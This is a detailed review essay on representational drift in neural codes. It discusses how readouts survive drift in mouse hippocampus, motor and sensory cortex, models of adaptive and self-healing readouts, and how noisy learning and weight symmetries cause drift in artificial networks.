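The best evidence that a readout can survive drift comes from CA1, in the hippocampus. For *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath's team let five mice explore enclosures of six shapes over 32 days. Two shapes were familiar to the mice, and the other four were intermediate between them. The intermediate shapes were important because earlier studies had compared places whose neural codes had nothing in common from the start, so drift had no partial resemblance to distort. The team imaged CA1 for 20 minutes a day in one enclosure, repeated the series of shapes five times, and tracked 4,070 cells.

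For every pair of sessions, the researchers measured how similar the cells' firing maps were on average. They then used nonmetric multidimensional scaling to plot each session as a point on a flat chart, with similar sessions close together. The sessions were spread out in one direction by the shape of the enclosure and in another by date. In all five mice, the two directions were nearly at right angles (between 84.7 and 99.7 degrees).

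Drift also moved the codes for the two familiar enclosures in nearly the same direction on the chart, differing by 4 to 24 degrees. This resembles the relatively harmless case in which every pattern undergoes the same change. The team simulated several kinds of drift, and only drift that built up the same way regardless of enclosure reproduced the chart. When the simulated drift was separate for each enclosure, the points fanned out from the centre.

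The paper describes the drift as orthogonal to the code for context "in network space", but the right angle appears on the chart, not in the firing rates of hundreds of cells that the condition w·d = 0 concerns. The chart reduces their similarities to two dimensions, keeps only the ranking of the distances, and had to be fitted to all 32 sessions at once. The chart makes null-space drift plausible but doesn't test for it.

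A second analysis comes closer to testing a fixed readout. The researchers compared a session from another time with each of the six sessions in a reference series, and guessed that the mouse was in the enclosure whose reference session matched best. The guesses remained accurate even when 19 or more days separated the session from the reference, although the best match became weaker. The researchers did not refit the reference to account for the elapsed time.

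This procedure is close to a fixed weighted sum. If two stored patterns A and B are about equally strong, a new pattern r matches A better than B when r·(A − B) is positive, so A − B acts as a set of weights. The procedure worked whether the team used only cells active in both sessions or all cells, with missing ones counted as silent. Using all cells is more realistic, because a downstream neuron's inputs cannot be limited in advance to the cells that will be active on both days.

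The result does not show that the mouse's own brain could use a fixed readout. Each comparison used maps averaged over a 20-minute session, and a mouse has to recognise its surroundings much faster. With only five animals, the team could also have missed a modest decline in accuracy. The geometry was not entirely constant either. The maps of the two familiar enclosures were less alike in the last series than in the first, possibly because the mice were still learning to tell them apart, and this change may have made accurate readout easier.

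A readout might avoid much of the drift by relying on cells with a clear code for the shape of the enclosure. Among 1,647 cells that the researchers identified in at least half of the sessions, many had maps that changed mainly with shape, and others had maps that changed mainly with time. Cells with a clear code for shape in one series tended to have steadier maps in the other series, even weeks apart, and this held after the team matched the cells for firing rate. Some of the stability in CA1 may therefore come from relatively steady cells, which is closer to the old engram view than the phrase "preserved despite neural drift" suggests.

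### Two years of reaching

*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) reports stability over a much longer period, but finding it required more fitting. Six monkeys learned to move a handle from a central position to one of several targets around it. Implanted grids of 96 electrodes recorded activity in the motor, premotor or somatosensory cortex for periods ranging from about three weeks to two years. The monkeys' hand movements stayed much the same, while the activity at each electrode changed greatly.

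The researchers first simplified each day's recordings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few weighted combinations of electrodes that capture most of the variation. They kept ten combinations for the primary motor cortex. They call the rise and fall of these combinations during a movement the latent dynamics.

They then applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to every pair of days. CCA recombines the ten signals from each day so that the two sets match as closely as possible. The team first had to line up the trials, so that each moment of a reach on one day corresponded to the same moment of a reach to the same target on the other.

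To judge how much the remixing helped, Gallego and colleagues compared the match between two days with the match between two sets of trials from a single day, which is about the best anyone could expect. In one monkey's motor cortex, the match between days reached 93 per cent of that standard after this alignment and 38 per cent without it. A decoder of hand velocity trained on one day also worked nearly as well on aligned activity from another day, up to two years later. The performance of a decoder given the raw recordings fell substantially across days.

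Alignment did not always work so well. In one example, a decoder used activity in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, to predict which of eight targets a monkey was about to reach for. It was right 73 per cent of the time when trained and tested on the same day. When trained and tested on different days, it was right 54 per cent of the time with alignment and 23 per cent without. Chance was 12.5 per cent.

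These results support a readout that someone realigns, not a fixed one. The fixed decoders' failure is not good evidence of drift either, because the electrodes picked up different neurons over time. Gallego and colleagues attribute much of the change in their recordings to this turnover. The monkey's downstream circuits might have kept receiving signals from the same neurons, and those neurons may hardly have drifted. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* (2026) describes the latent dynamics as stable over long periods, but the stability of single neurons' firing patterns as unresolved.

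Gallego and colleagues also consider whether CCA is so powerful that it could make an unstable code look stable. CCA can undo any linear change, including stretching and tilting. If the activity doubled along one of the ten dimensions and halved along another, the distances between patterns would change, but the score after alignment would still be perfect. A high score therefore does not show that the geometry of the code is intact. But there are limits to what CCA can align. The score dropped when the team distorted the signals nonlinearly, and it was lower for simulated neurons that merely followed hand movements than for the real neurons.

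The limits of alignment are clearest when researchers apply it to different animals. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* used the same combination of PCA and CCA to compare monkeys doing the same reaching task, and reports that the latent dynamics are preserved across monkeys. If alignment can match activity between two monkeys, which share no neurons or synapses, then matching a single monkey's activity on two days cannot prove that it used the same carriers on both. But the result is evidence that different sets of neurons can carry out the same process, which the fixed-carrier claim would give us reason to doubt.

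The method has since produced similar findings in people. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two participants with implanted electrodes who imagined reaching for targets, over 1,106 and 871 days.

### Four areas of cortex that change together

The most detailed evidence that drift preserves geometry comes from *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, a June 2026 preprint by Peters, Hope and colleagues. They imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. The mice walked around a figure-of-eight maze while attached to a robotic arm, which carried a microscope that could image visual, motor, somatosensory and retrosplenial cortex at the same time. Unlike the monkey study, this one tracked individual cells, and the team could find about half of them again in any other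 given session.

Activity at the same position in the maze became steadily less similar from session to session. The correlation was 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and 0.12 between the first and the last. All four areas changed at about the same pace, and the similarity fell to roughly 37 per cent of its starting value in nine or ten sessions, or about a month. The rate of change was nearly the same when the team controlled for the mouse's speed and acceleration and the force it applied to the arm.

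To measure the geometry, Peters and colleagues divided the maze into 36 stretches and calculated how similar the population's activity was for every pair. They made one table of these similarities per session, and the tables hardly changed. The correlation between tables from two sessions averaged 0.957, and it was still 0.939 for the sessions furthest apart. Stretches that evoked similar activity at the start still did so at the end, though the neurons involved had changed.

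The team then looked for a rotation that would turn one session's activity into another's. A rotation, which here can include a reflection, moves all the patterns together and leaves the distances and angles between them unchanged. Reshuffling the three neurons in the worked example is one such transformation. The activity patterns from two sessions had an average correlation of 0.334 before the rotation and 0.979 after it.

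This second figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had to fit a new rotation for each pair of sessions, using the activity at all 36 positions, and then scored it on the same positions. When they scrambled the positions, the fitted rotation still had a correlation of 0.497. Also, a rotation can line up two sets of patterns perfectly only if the distances and angles within them already match, so its success largely repeats the finding about the tables. A stricter test would fit the rotation to some parts of the maze and score it on the rest.

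The tables probably make the geometry look more specific than it is. In almost any code for position, neighbouring places evoke similar activity, and the researchers added to this similarity by smoothing the signals over time. That similarity alone would make the tables from different sessions resemble each other. The control shuffled the positions, which removed this resemblance too, so its correlation of 0.210 cannot show how much of the 0.957 reflects anything beyond the order of places along the track.

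Recordings from the mouse visual cortex show weaker preservation. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, made similar tables for a set of visual stimuli and found a correlation of only about 0.4 between sessions, whether the sessions were close together or far apart. By the test that separates drift from noise, this suggests that the geometry fluctuates within limits and does not keep moving away from where it began, though it is still far from fixed. Visual stimuli have no natural order like that of places along a track, which may explain part of the gap between 0.4 and 0.957.

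In the title of the preprint by Peters and colleagues, "coordinated" refers to the amount of change. When one area changed more between two sessions than its average rate predicted, the other areas usually did too, with an average correlation of 0.66. Allowing for the mouse's behaviour reduced this only to 0.58. But the team notes that its statistical test cannot exclude causes that affect a whole session, such as recording quality or the general state of the brain. Even if the coordination is real, it does not show that each area adjusts its readout of the others to match their changes, because two areas could change by the same amount on the same days but in unrelated directions.

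Drift in the hippocampus may preserve geometry in a similar way. The conference poster *Representational drift in hippocampal CA1 is geometrically preserved* (Sylte, 2026) describes this drift as a shift of the whole set of patterns combined with a rotation. After correcting for both, Sylte could recover the cells' spatial tuning on later days. The shift fits the common direction of drift that Keinath's team saw on its charts. The rotation is more of a problem for a fixed readout because it can move activity from the null space into the coding subspace.

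Sylte realigns the activity before finding the strongest evidence of stability, as do Peters and colleagues. Experimenters can do this because they have recordings of both the old and the new activity. A brain has no such record of last month's activity, so it would need another way to work out the correction. Rule and colleagues tested directly whether a correction is needed by fitting a readout to one day of the T-maze recordings and then keeping its weights fixed. Drift steadily degraded the readout.

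## How could the brain keep a readout working when drift damages it?

A readout that fails because the code has drifted can recover if its weights change to match. Rule and colleagues used the T-maze recordings to estimate how large those changes would have to be, and tested a simple learning rule that could make them. It is harder to explain how each synapse could change in the right direction. Later models propose several mechanisms for this that depend less on feedback from outside the brain.

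### One set of weights for many days

Rule and colleagues fitted the fixed readout to one day's data. On that day, it estimated the mouse's position in the 4.5-metre maze with an average error of about 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for chance. Its error was larger on other days.

Relying only on the best cells would probably not protect a readout from drift, because a cell's past reliability did not guarantee that it would stay reliable. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough for a good estimate on a given day, but at most 1 per cent of the cells consistently ranked in the top tenth, and at most 13 per cent in the top half. In CA1, by contrast, cells with a clear code for the shape of an enclosure tended to be steadier.

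There was another possibility. The neurons carry overlapping information, so many different sets of weights work almost equally well on any one day, and one of those sets might also work on the other days. To find it, the team fitted a single set of weights M to all the days together, choosing the M that minimised

Σ_d ‖x_d − Mᵀz_d‖²,

where z_d is the neural activity on day d and x_d is what the mouse was actually doing, such as its position. This compromise decoder gave usable estimates in all four mice, but its errors were larger than those of decoders fitted separately to each day.

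Overlapping information might let a compromise decoder work even if drift were random. To test this, the researchers simulated a code that drifted at random, just fast enough to degrade single-day decoders at the rate seen in the recordings. A compromise decoder did much worse on this simulated code than on the real one. The gap narrowed when the researchers confined the simulated drift to fewer dimensions. In three of the four mice, they could match the decoder's performance on the real code with drift in 14 to 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total.

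The match does not prove that real drift is confined in this way, and the team does not rule out other explanations. The analysis also covered only 7 to 15 days per mouse, and only neurons that the team could identify in every session. If neurons that became inactive were harder to identify, the analysis may underestimate the drift.

Rule and colleagues also measured the direction of the drift, on a scale where 0 means chance alignment and 1 means perfect alignment. The drift's average alignment with the directions in which activity already varied from run to run on the same day was 0.36. Its alignment with the directions that distinguish one position from another was 0.15, while random drift would rarely have scored above about 0.07. Much of the drift therefore resembles noise that a good readout has to tolerate anyway, but too much of it lies along the position-coding directions for a readout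 with fixed weights to keep working.

### How much the weights would have to change

To find the smallest sufficient correction, the team gave each day its own weights M_d but added a penalty for changing them between sessions. The quantity to minimise became

(1 − λ) Σ_d ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ_d ‖M_(d+1) − M_d‖².

When λ is 0, weight changes are not penalized, and each day gets a separate decoder. As λ approaches 1, the penalty becomes so large that the weights hardly change, which gives the compromise decoder. Between these extremes, weight changes of about 12 to 25 per cent per session recovered most of the lost accuracy.

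A brain could not do this calculation, which fits all the days at once, so that the weights for Monday depend partly on Friday's activity. The calculation shows how much change would be enough, but a living circuit would have to find the right changes as it went along.

### Learning from errors

For this purpose Rule and colleagues used the least-mean-squares rule, a standard method from engineering. At each moment, the readout adds up its weighted inputs to produce an estimate. Subtracting the estimate from the true value gives the prediction error e. Each weight wᵢ then changes by

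Δwᵢ = η · e · zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activity of the neuron on that connection and η is a small number, the learning rate. If the estimate was too low, the weights of the active neurons rise, and those of the most active neurons rise most. Silent neurons keep their weights. A synapse needs only its own weight, the activity that reaches it and an error signal that is the same for every synapse on the cell. It needs no information about which neurons have drifted.

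The rule can repair the readout in the three-neuron example, where drift cut the output of the readout (2, 1, 0) from 10 to 6 for stimulus A and raised it from 2 to 5 for stimulus B. A now evokes the activity (1, 4, 2), and the error is 10 − 6 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.02, the weights change by 0.02 × 4 × (1, 4, 2) = (0.08, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output for A to 7.68. When B appears next, the output is 5.48 instead of 2, so the rule lowers the first two weights slightly. If A and B keep alternating, the weights settle at about (0.03, 1.94, 1.10), and the outputs return to 10 and 2.

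The researchers fitted initial weights to the first two recorded sessions, then let the rule update them at every time-point. For one mouse, using 144 neurons, the average error in position was 47 centimetres, within 3 per cent of the compromise decoder's error. The weights changed by about 10 per cent per session. Without the updates, the initial decoder steadily lost accuracy.

The rule succeeded partly because real drift is easier to follow than random drift. To do equally well on a randomly drifting code, the weights had to change by 93 per cent a day. When the team limited them to 10 per cent a day on that code, the squared error was 1.3 times the variance of the quantity being estimated, which is worse than guessing the average every time. Each synapse also needs to change less when the readout has more inputs. When the team pooled 1,238 cells from different mice into one artificial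 population, the weights needed to change by less than 4 per cent a day. A cortical neuron typically has far more inputs than the 100 to 200 cells recorded in a single mouse, so 10 per cent a day may overestimate the change needed in the brain.

The weak point is the source of the error signal. In the analysis, it came from the virtual-reality system's record of the mouse's position, speed and heading, and no part of the mouse's brain has such a record. The rule could compare its estimate with the true values at every imaging frame, about five times a second.

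Rule and colleagues suggest two kinds of signal that an animal might have instead. One is a mismatch between its internal estimate and the outside world, for example when activity in the parietal cortex indicates the junction while the animal still sees the stem of the maze. The other is a mismatch between the activity one brain circuit predicts in another and the activity that occurs. A missing reward after a wrong turn could also help, but this happens at most once per run, and rarely in mice that choose correctly nine times out of ten. Predictions from other circuits could arrive much more often, but they are unreliable if those circuits are drifting too.

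### A readout that teaches itself

Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, proposed a readout that needs no outside error signal because it learns from its own output. It combines two known processes, Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity. In Hebbian plasticity, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. In homeostatic plasticity, a neuron adjusts itself to keep the average and variability of its firing rate close to set levels.

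Suppose a downstream neuron fires when the animal is halfway along a track, because twenty input neurons fire there. Drift then makes one of the twenty fire at a different place. The remaining nineteen still make the downstream neuron fire at the halfway point, but less strongly. The weaker response triggers Hebbian learning, which strengthens every input that is active when the neuron fires, including any cell that drift has newly tuned to the halfway point. That cell then helps drive the neuron when another of the original twenty stops firing there.

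The rule for the weights w, slightly simplified, is

Δw ∝ δ(⟨xy⟩ − w) − ρw,

where x is the activity of the inputs, y is the neuron's own output and ⟨xy⟩ is the average of their product over all places on the track. The term δ measures how far the neuron's variability has fallen below its target, and ρ is a slow decay. The animal's true position appears nowhere in the rule. The meaning of the readout depends on redundancy, because at any moment most of the inputs are still right and can correct the few that have changed.

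Rule and O'Leary changed 100 simulated input neurons one at a time and compared the rule with simpler readouts. With fixed weights, the downstream neuron kept its preferred place for some time but fired less and less. With homeostasis alone, it became more sensitive to make up for the lost input. This worked for small amounts of drift, but after a large share of the inputs had changed, the neuron switched to a random new place. With both processes, it still fired at the original place after 200 changes, enough to replace the whole input code twice.

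Over longer periods, though, the neuron loses its original tuning, because Hebbian learning favours the few places where the inputs vary most. In simulations with 60 readout neurons and ten complete turnovers of the input code, Rule and O'Leary made the neurons compete by dividing each one's activity by the population average. This kept the neurons' preferred locations spread out along the track, but neurons could still swap locations. After a swap, the population holds as much information as before, but a later stage that relies on one of these neurons to signal the junction will be wrong.

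To prevent this, Rule and O'Leary added connections among the readout neurons that store which of them normally fire together. If drift distorts the activity of a few neurons, the others pull it back towards the familiar pattern. These connections act as an internal model, and they kept the readout stable for much longer. The readout also tolerated random changes in its own weights of about 8 per cent of their variance a day, which destabilised readouts without the internal model.

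The most durable version of self-healing still has a fixed carrier, because the connections of its internal model never changed after the initial learning. The input neurons and the weights from them can change, but the system needs a stable record of how the readout neurons relate to one another. Rule and O'Leary acknowledge that they are assuming some circuits do not drift, and point to evidence of stable tuning in areas such as the motor cortex, where the findings are mixed.

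Even a perfect record of these relations cannot always preserve what the neurons represent. On a circular track, every neuron's preferred place can slowly shift by the same amount in the same direction. The neurons keep their order and spacing, so comparing them with the internal model reveals no error, even though each now represents a different place. Rule and O'Leary saw this slow rotation in their simulations. It does not happen in a T-shaped maze, because the maze's parts are not interchangeable. When the structure of the task does not determine what each neuron represents, the brain needs some contact with the outside world to determine it.

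The model also assumes that the geometry of the input code stays the same on average, and Rule and O'Leary attribute much of the readout's robustness to this stability. The assumption looks reasonable for the cortex of mice walking a familiar maze, but less so for the visual cortex, where the geometry varied much more between sessions. Nobody has confirmed their prediction that a shortfall in a neuron's variability controls its Hebbian learning.

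Whether drift came in small steps or sudden jumps made little difference to the self-healing readout, but it may matter for other readouts. Micou and O'Leary show that an adaptive readout can use abrupt jumps in a few cells to stay more stable. A plausible reason is that when most cells have not changed, the few that suddenly stop matching them are easy to identify, whereas small changes across the whole population are hard to tell from noise.

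### Memories that move from neuron to neuron

In Rule and O'Leary's model, one population of neurons drifts and another follows it. *Drifting Assemblies for Persistent Memory* (Kalle Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which the memory itself drifts. Each memory is an assembly, a group of neurons with strong connections to one another, and other neurons eventually replace every member of the group.

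Noisy activity and the turnover of synapses weaken a neuron's connections to its assembly and can connect it to a different one. Suppose an assembly links a tone to freezing in fear. When a new neuron joins, it starts to fire with the existing members. Hebbian plasticity then strengthens its connections with the neurons that signal the tone and those that trigger the freezing, while homeostatic plasticity limits the total strength of the connections. By the time the last original member leaves, the neurons for the tone and the freezing are both connected to the new group.

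The assembly keeps its meaning because most of its members stay in place during each exchange, so the exchange has to be gradual. If most members left at once, too few would remain to guide the new members' connections, and the tone would lose its link to the freezing.

A later model, *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics*, compared two networks that differed only in their learning rate. (STDP, or spike-timing-dependent plasticity, is a form of Hebbian learning that depends on the order in which two neurons fire.) Assemblies in the slower network kept their neurons, while those in the faster network exchanged all of them. An observer could not have connected the old and new groups by comparing only the beginning and the end, but could have followed each memory throughout by comparing the groups at short intervals.

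The published peer review of *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* describes a model in which an output neuron keeps updating its weights as the group of neurons representing a memory changes. The output neuron always fired more than one with randomly shuffled weights, so it had not lost the memory. But to guide behaviour, an output must also distinguish one memory from another, which is harder to show.

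### Repair during rest

Both self-healing codes and drifting assemblies depend on the relevant neurons being active often enough. An animal does not keep revisiting every place or reliving every event, so some of this activity probably has to arise while it rests or sleeps. Experiments have found that learning-related activity patterns reappear in the cortex, mostly during rest or sleep.

*Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover* (Fauth and van Rossum, 2019) simulated how reactivation during rest could preserve a memory while its synapses come and go. The network first learned several patterns, each stored as an assembly of neurons. It then alternated between changing sensory input and rest. During rest, the connections within an assembly were strong enough for its neurons to excite one another into a burst of activity without outside stimulus.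 The burst strengthened their shared synapses, and strong synapses were less likely to disappear, so new synapses between the same neurons had a good chance of surviving as old ones vanished. About 10 per cent of an assembly's synapses changed each day, yet the assembly as a whole grew stronger.

Without the rest periods, the synapses weakened and then disappeared over several days. Assemblies also lost synapses when periods of sensory input lasted more than about 20 hours, so rest had to be frequent. Once an assembly was too weak to start a burst, nothing in the model could restore it.

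In Fauth and van Rossum's model, synapse turnover made memories more secure. When they stopped synapses from forming and disappearing after the learning phase, the memories survived for about 100 hours, until a long period of sensory input weakened the assemblies so much that all of them were lost. In the normal network, the number of connections grew during rest, which gave the assemblies a reserve for such periods.

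The result counts against the fixed-carrier claim for synapses but not for neurons, because each assembly kept the same neurons throughout. Internal repair through reactivation strengthens an assembly whether or not what it stores is true, so rest would probably strengthen a mistake too. The self-healing readout has the same limitation, since it treats its own output as correct. The error-driven rule can recover from a large mistake if the error signal is accurate, but unlike the other models, it needs a source of truth.

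### Does a real brain do this?

These models show that known biological processes could compensate for drift, but direct evidence that a downstream area adjusts its connections to follow drift upstream is hard to find. In 2020, Rule and colleagues called for experiments to look for error signals passing between areas. Six years later, Micou and O'Leary still consider it an open question whether downstream regions track the changes, and Yuan and colleagues also ask how the brain keeps its readout stable.

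Most studies of drift have examined one brain area at a time, as Peters and colleagues note, and even their own recordings from four areas cannot show whether the connections between areas adapt. To show that they do, researchers would have to follow neurons in two connected areas for weeks, find a downstream neuron with steady tuning, and show that its strongest inputs shift from cells that are losing the relevant tuning to cells that are gaining it.

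A further experiment could block plasticity in the downstream area of a trained animal while the upstream code keeps drifting. If behaviour depends on compensation there, performance should decline over the following days, roughly as a fixed decoder's does. If performance stays the same, the brain's readout must either be less sensitive to drift than the decoders fitted so far or rely partly on another area.

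## What causes drift, and does it do anything useful?

Drift in brains and artificial networks may share a basic cause. In both, a network can do the same task with many different settings of its connections, and noisy learning can move it from one good setting to another. Experiments in animals also point to more specific influences, such as the time an animal spends in a place and activity in one part of the hippocampus.

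### Many settings, one output

The smallest network that can drift has a single hidden neuron. The input x reaches this neuron through a weight w₁, so its response is w₁x. The neuron reaches the output through a second weight, w₂:

output = w₂ · w₁ · x.

Suppose the task is to output 6x. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3) do this, and so do (3, 2). If the weights move from (2, 3) to (3, 2), the hidden neuron's response to x = 1 rises from 2 to 3, but the output stays at 6. Any pair whose product is 6 works equally well. On a graph with one weight on each axis, these pairs form a curve, and the weights can move along it without causing an error.

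Training alone would not move the weights along the curve, because the error is zero everywhere on it. Suppose noise raises w₁ from 2 to 2.1. The output for x = 1 becomes 6.3, which is too high. Training in small steps then lowers both weights, because both contribute to the output, until the output is 6 again at about (2.03, 2.95). The weights have not returned to (2, 3), and thousands of such disturbances could move them a long way along the curve.

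If the readout weight w₂ were fixed at 3, the output would become wrong as w₁ drifted. The output stays correct here because the same error signal adjusts both weights. The theory therefore assumes a kind of ongoing correction that nobody has yet demonstrated between two areas of a real brain.

### Noise in the training examples

Artificial networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch of examples. Each example pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, so learning is noisy even without other disturbances. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated how much drift this noise causes. They studied a linear network with one hidden layer that learned to reproduce its input, with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights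 towards zero.

Weight decay removes the freedom to trade w₁ against w₂ in the smallest network, because the penalty is lowest when the two are equal. Larger networks can still rotate their hidden activity. For example, if stimulus A evokes the activity (1, 0) in two hidden neurons and B evokes (0, 1), a rotation of 30 degrees changes these responses to about (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). (Activity can be negative in such a simplified network.) The rotation changes the tuning of both neurons but preserves the geometry of the code, and output weights that rotate by the same amount still give the right answers.

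Once the network has learned its task, training corrects any disturbance that raises the loss, so in those directions the weights only fluctuate. Nothing opposes the rotations, which add up to a random walk. For n independent inputs of equal variance, the activity pattern for a stimulus turns at the rate

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ),

where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the weight decay. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the drift per training step to an eighth. Two of the three factors of η come from the squared size of each step. The third arises because a step moves the network along the set of solutions only if the weights are already slightly off it, and their squared distance from it is proportional to η. Without weight decay, D is zero in this model, because a network that reproduces every input perfectly has nothing to learn from any example.

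Pashakhanloo and Koulakov then made one stimulus more common than the rest, and it always drifted more slowly than the others. If it makes up half of the examples, their formula for large networks gives it a little under half the drift rate of the others. The slower drift agrees with the recordings from the piriform cortex, where responses to familiar odours drifted less. But in the model, making one stimulus more common speeds up drift per training step for every stimulus, including the common one, though it speeds up the others more.

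Stimuli that need no response can also contribute to drift. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studied networks that had learned to ignore part of their input, using both gradient descent and Hebbian rules. In the simplest of these networks, an example with only relevant or only irrelevant input causes no change once learning is complete. An example that mixes the two disturbs the weights, and the responses to relevant stimuli drift as the network recovers. Drift was faster when the irrelevant input varied more or had more dimensions. For a mouse in a maze, stray smells and sounds might have this effect. They are unlikely to be the main cause of drift in CA1, though, since place cells still drifted in the treadmill experiment that kept sights and smells nearly constant.

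### Drift towards flatter solutions

A random walk among equally good solutions need not favour any of them, but solutions with the same loss can differ in other ways. In the smallest network, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) are both perfect. If noise adds 0.1 to each weight, the output for x = 1 rises from 6 to 6.51 in the first case and to 6.71 in the second. Researchers call the loss flatter around (2, 3) because the same noise increases it less there.

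In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) found that noisy learning slowly moves networks towards flatter solutions. They trained a network to predict what a simulated agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. The hidden units became tuned to position, much like place cells. The network soon reached a low error, but the tuning kept changing as the team trained it for far longer, with a little noise in every update. Over time, fewer units stayed active, and the remaining active units carried more information about position.

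The set of solutions is like the floor of a valley whose walls are less steep at one end. When noise pushes the network up a wall, training moves it down the steepest slope. This takes it mostly back to the floor but also slightly towards the gentler end, so repeated pushes move it in that direction. In this network, silent units help make the walls less steep, because small changes to their weights leave them silent and don't affect the output.

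Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise. Nearly all had a short period of learning followed by a much longer period of directed drift. Once the loss landscape around a network could get no flatter, its units kept changing their tuning without any overall trend. Gradient descent without noise produced no drift, but Adam, a widely used training method, made networks sparser even without added noise.

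Recordings of CA1 from four laboratories fit this account. Over periods from 200 minutes to 11 days, as mice and rats explored an environment that was new or only briefly familiar, the number or share of active place cells fell and each cell became more informative. Both measures were steady in a fifth dataset, from mice with six to nine days of earlier experience. Ratzon and colleagues suspect that most studies of drift have missed the directed period because they began after the animals had spent a long time in the environment. Some of the recorded animals may also have still been learning about their surroundings, which is harder to rule out in an animal than in a network with a known loss.

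### The same task with a different geometry

The exchange between w₁ and w₂ generalizes to tables of weights. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) write W₁ for the table of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ for the table out of it. For any matrix Q that has an inverse, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. With Q = 1.5, this turns the weights (2, 3) of the smallest network into (3, 2).

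Braun and colleagues characterised the complete set of solutions for linear networks with one hidden layer, and proved that such a network can solve a task with almost any geometry in its hidden layer. As an illustration, they chose weights for a network that places items in a hierarchy so that its hidden responses to those items formed the shape of an elephant. Two networks with the same hidden geometry can also do different things. A steady geometry, such as the one Peters and colleagues measured across the mouse cortex, is therefore neither necessary for stable function nor proof of it.

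The task determines the geometry only under further conditions, for example if the weights must also be as small as possible. Braun and colleagues found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights imposes such a condition, while requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Since synapses are noisy, this could explain why some cortical codes keep their geometry while the responses of individual neurons drift, although nobody has tested the idea in an animal.

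The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations gave similar results for a nonlinear one. The team rearranged the hidden responses of a network trained on handwritten digits until the responses resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's answer for any training image.

Two solutions that give the same outputs on the training inputs can give different outputs on others. Suppose the smallest network had a second input that was always zero in training, connected to the hidden neuron by a weight v. Noise could move v from 0 to 1 without affecting the loss, and the network's output would change only when the second input was nonzero. Weight decay would keep v near zero, which helps only if the network ought to ignore that input. Ratzon and colleagues make a similar point about brains, where two states that had looked identical might turn out to differ in new surroundings.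 An AI system's values could shift unnoticed in the same way.

### Synapses and excitability

In a brain, the noise could come from the synapses, which form and disappear even when the animal learns nothing. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that this turnover alone would eventually erase what the animal had learned. It produces drift instead of forgetting only if some other process maintains performance.

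Long-term imaging of mouse auditory cortex offers some evidence for this combination. In *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning*, a talk on this imaging, Eppler reported that when neurons responded to the same sounds, they later became more likely to fluctuate together from one trial to the next. Hebbian learning would have this effect. In his models, the pattern appeared only when Hebbian learning balanced random changes at the synapses. The evidence is indirect, because he inferred the changes in connections from neural activity.

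Slow changes in neurons' excitability could also cause drift. In one simulation, a network stored a memory on the first day and reactivated it on each of the next three, while a different group of neurons became unusually excitable each day. The excitable neurons fired along with the memory's existing ensemble, so Hebbian learning connected them to it, and older members gradually dropped out. This gradual drift occurred only when the boost in excitability was moderate. Without a boost, the ensemble stayed the same, and with a very large one, a new ensemble replaced it every day.

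This account is compatible with the finding that more excitable place cells drift less. A cell that remains excitable for weeks would stay in the ensemble, while cells whose excitability rises and falls would join and leave it.

### Experience or elapsed time?

Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues had mice run on two similar, familiar tracks for different lengths of time within a single day. Place cells drifted more the longer the mice had actively run on a track, regardless of the total time between visits. If drift came only from processes that continue at all times, such as synaptic turnover, it should have depended on how much time had passed and not on what the mice did.

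Over several weeks, time and experience affect different features of the neural code. Geva, Deitch and colleagues, in *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, followed CA1 neurons in mice that repeatedly visited two familiar environments (summarised in a commentary by Lee and Brandon, 2023). The passage of time predicted changes in how much the neurons fired, whereas active experience changed where in the environment they fired. Noisy learning is a natural explanation for the changes in spatial tuning. The changes in firing rate fit better with a slow process that continues between visits, such as fluctuating excitability, though the experiment did not identify the process.

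Drift may have different causes in other brain areas. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compared mice that performed a task daily for a week with mice that had a week's break. The paper reports that tuning in the medial prefrontal cortex changed by the same small amount in both groups, which suggests that time drives the slow drift there. In songbirds, by contrast, van der Veldt and colleagues describe drift in a song-control area after sleep or practice singing, when plasticity is greatest, but very little during performances.

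### Control by the dentate gyrus

In the experiments on time and experience, researchers could change drift only by changing what the animal did or when it did it. GoodSmith and colleagues instead reduced drift in CA1 by inhibiting granule cells in the dentate gyrus. They conclude that upstream circuits actively control drift, so it is not simply an intrinsic property of the CA1 population.

They also found that drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes rather than building up continuously during an experience. This is hard to reconcile with Khatib and colleagues' finding that drift increases with time spent running. Perhaps a longer run contains more transitions, depending on what the hippocampus treats as the start of a new episode.

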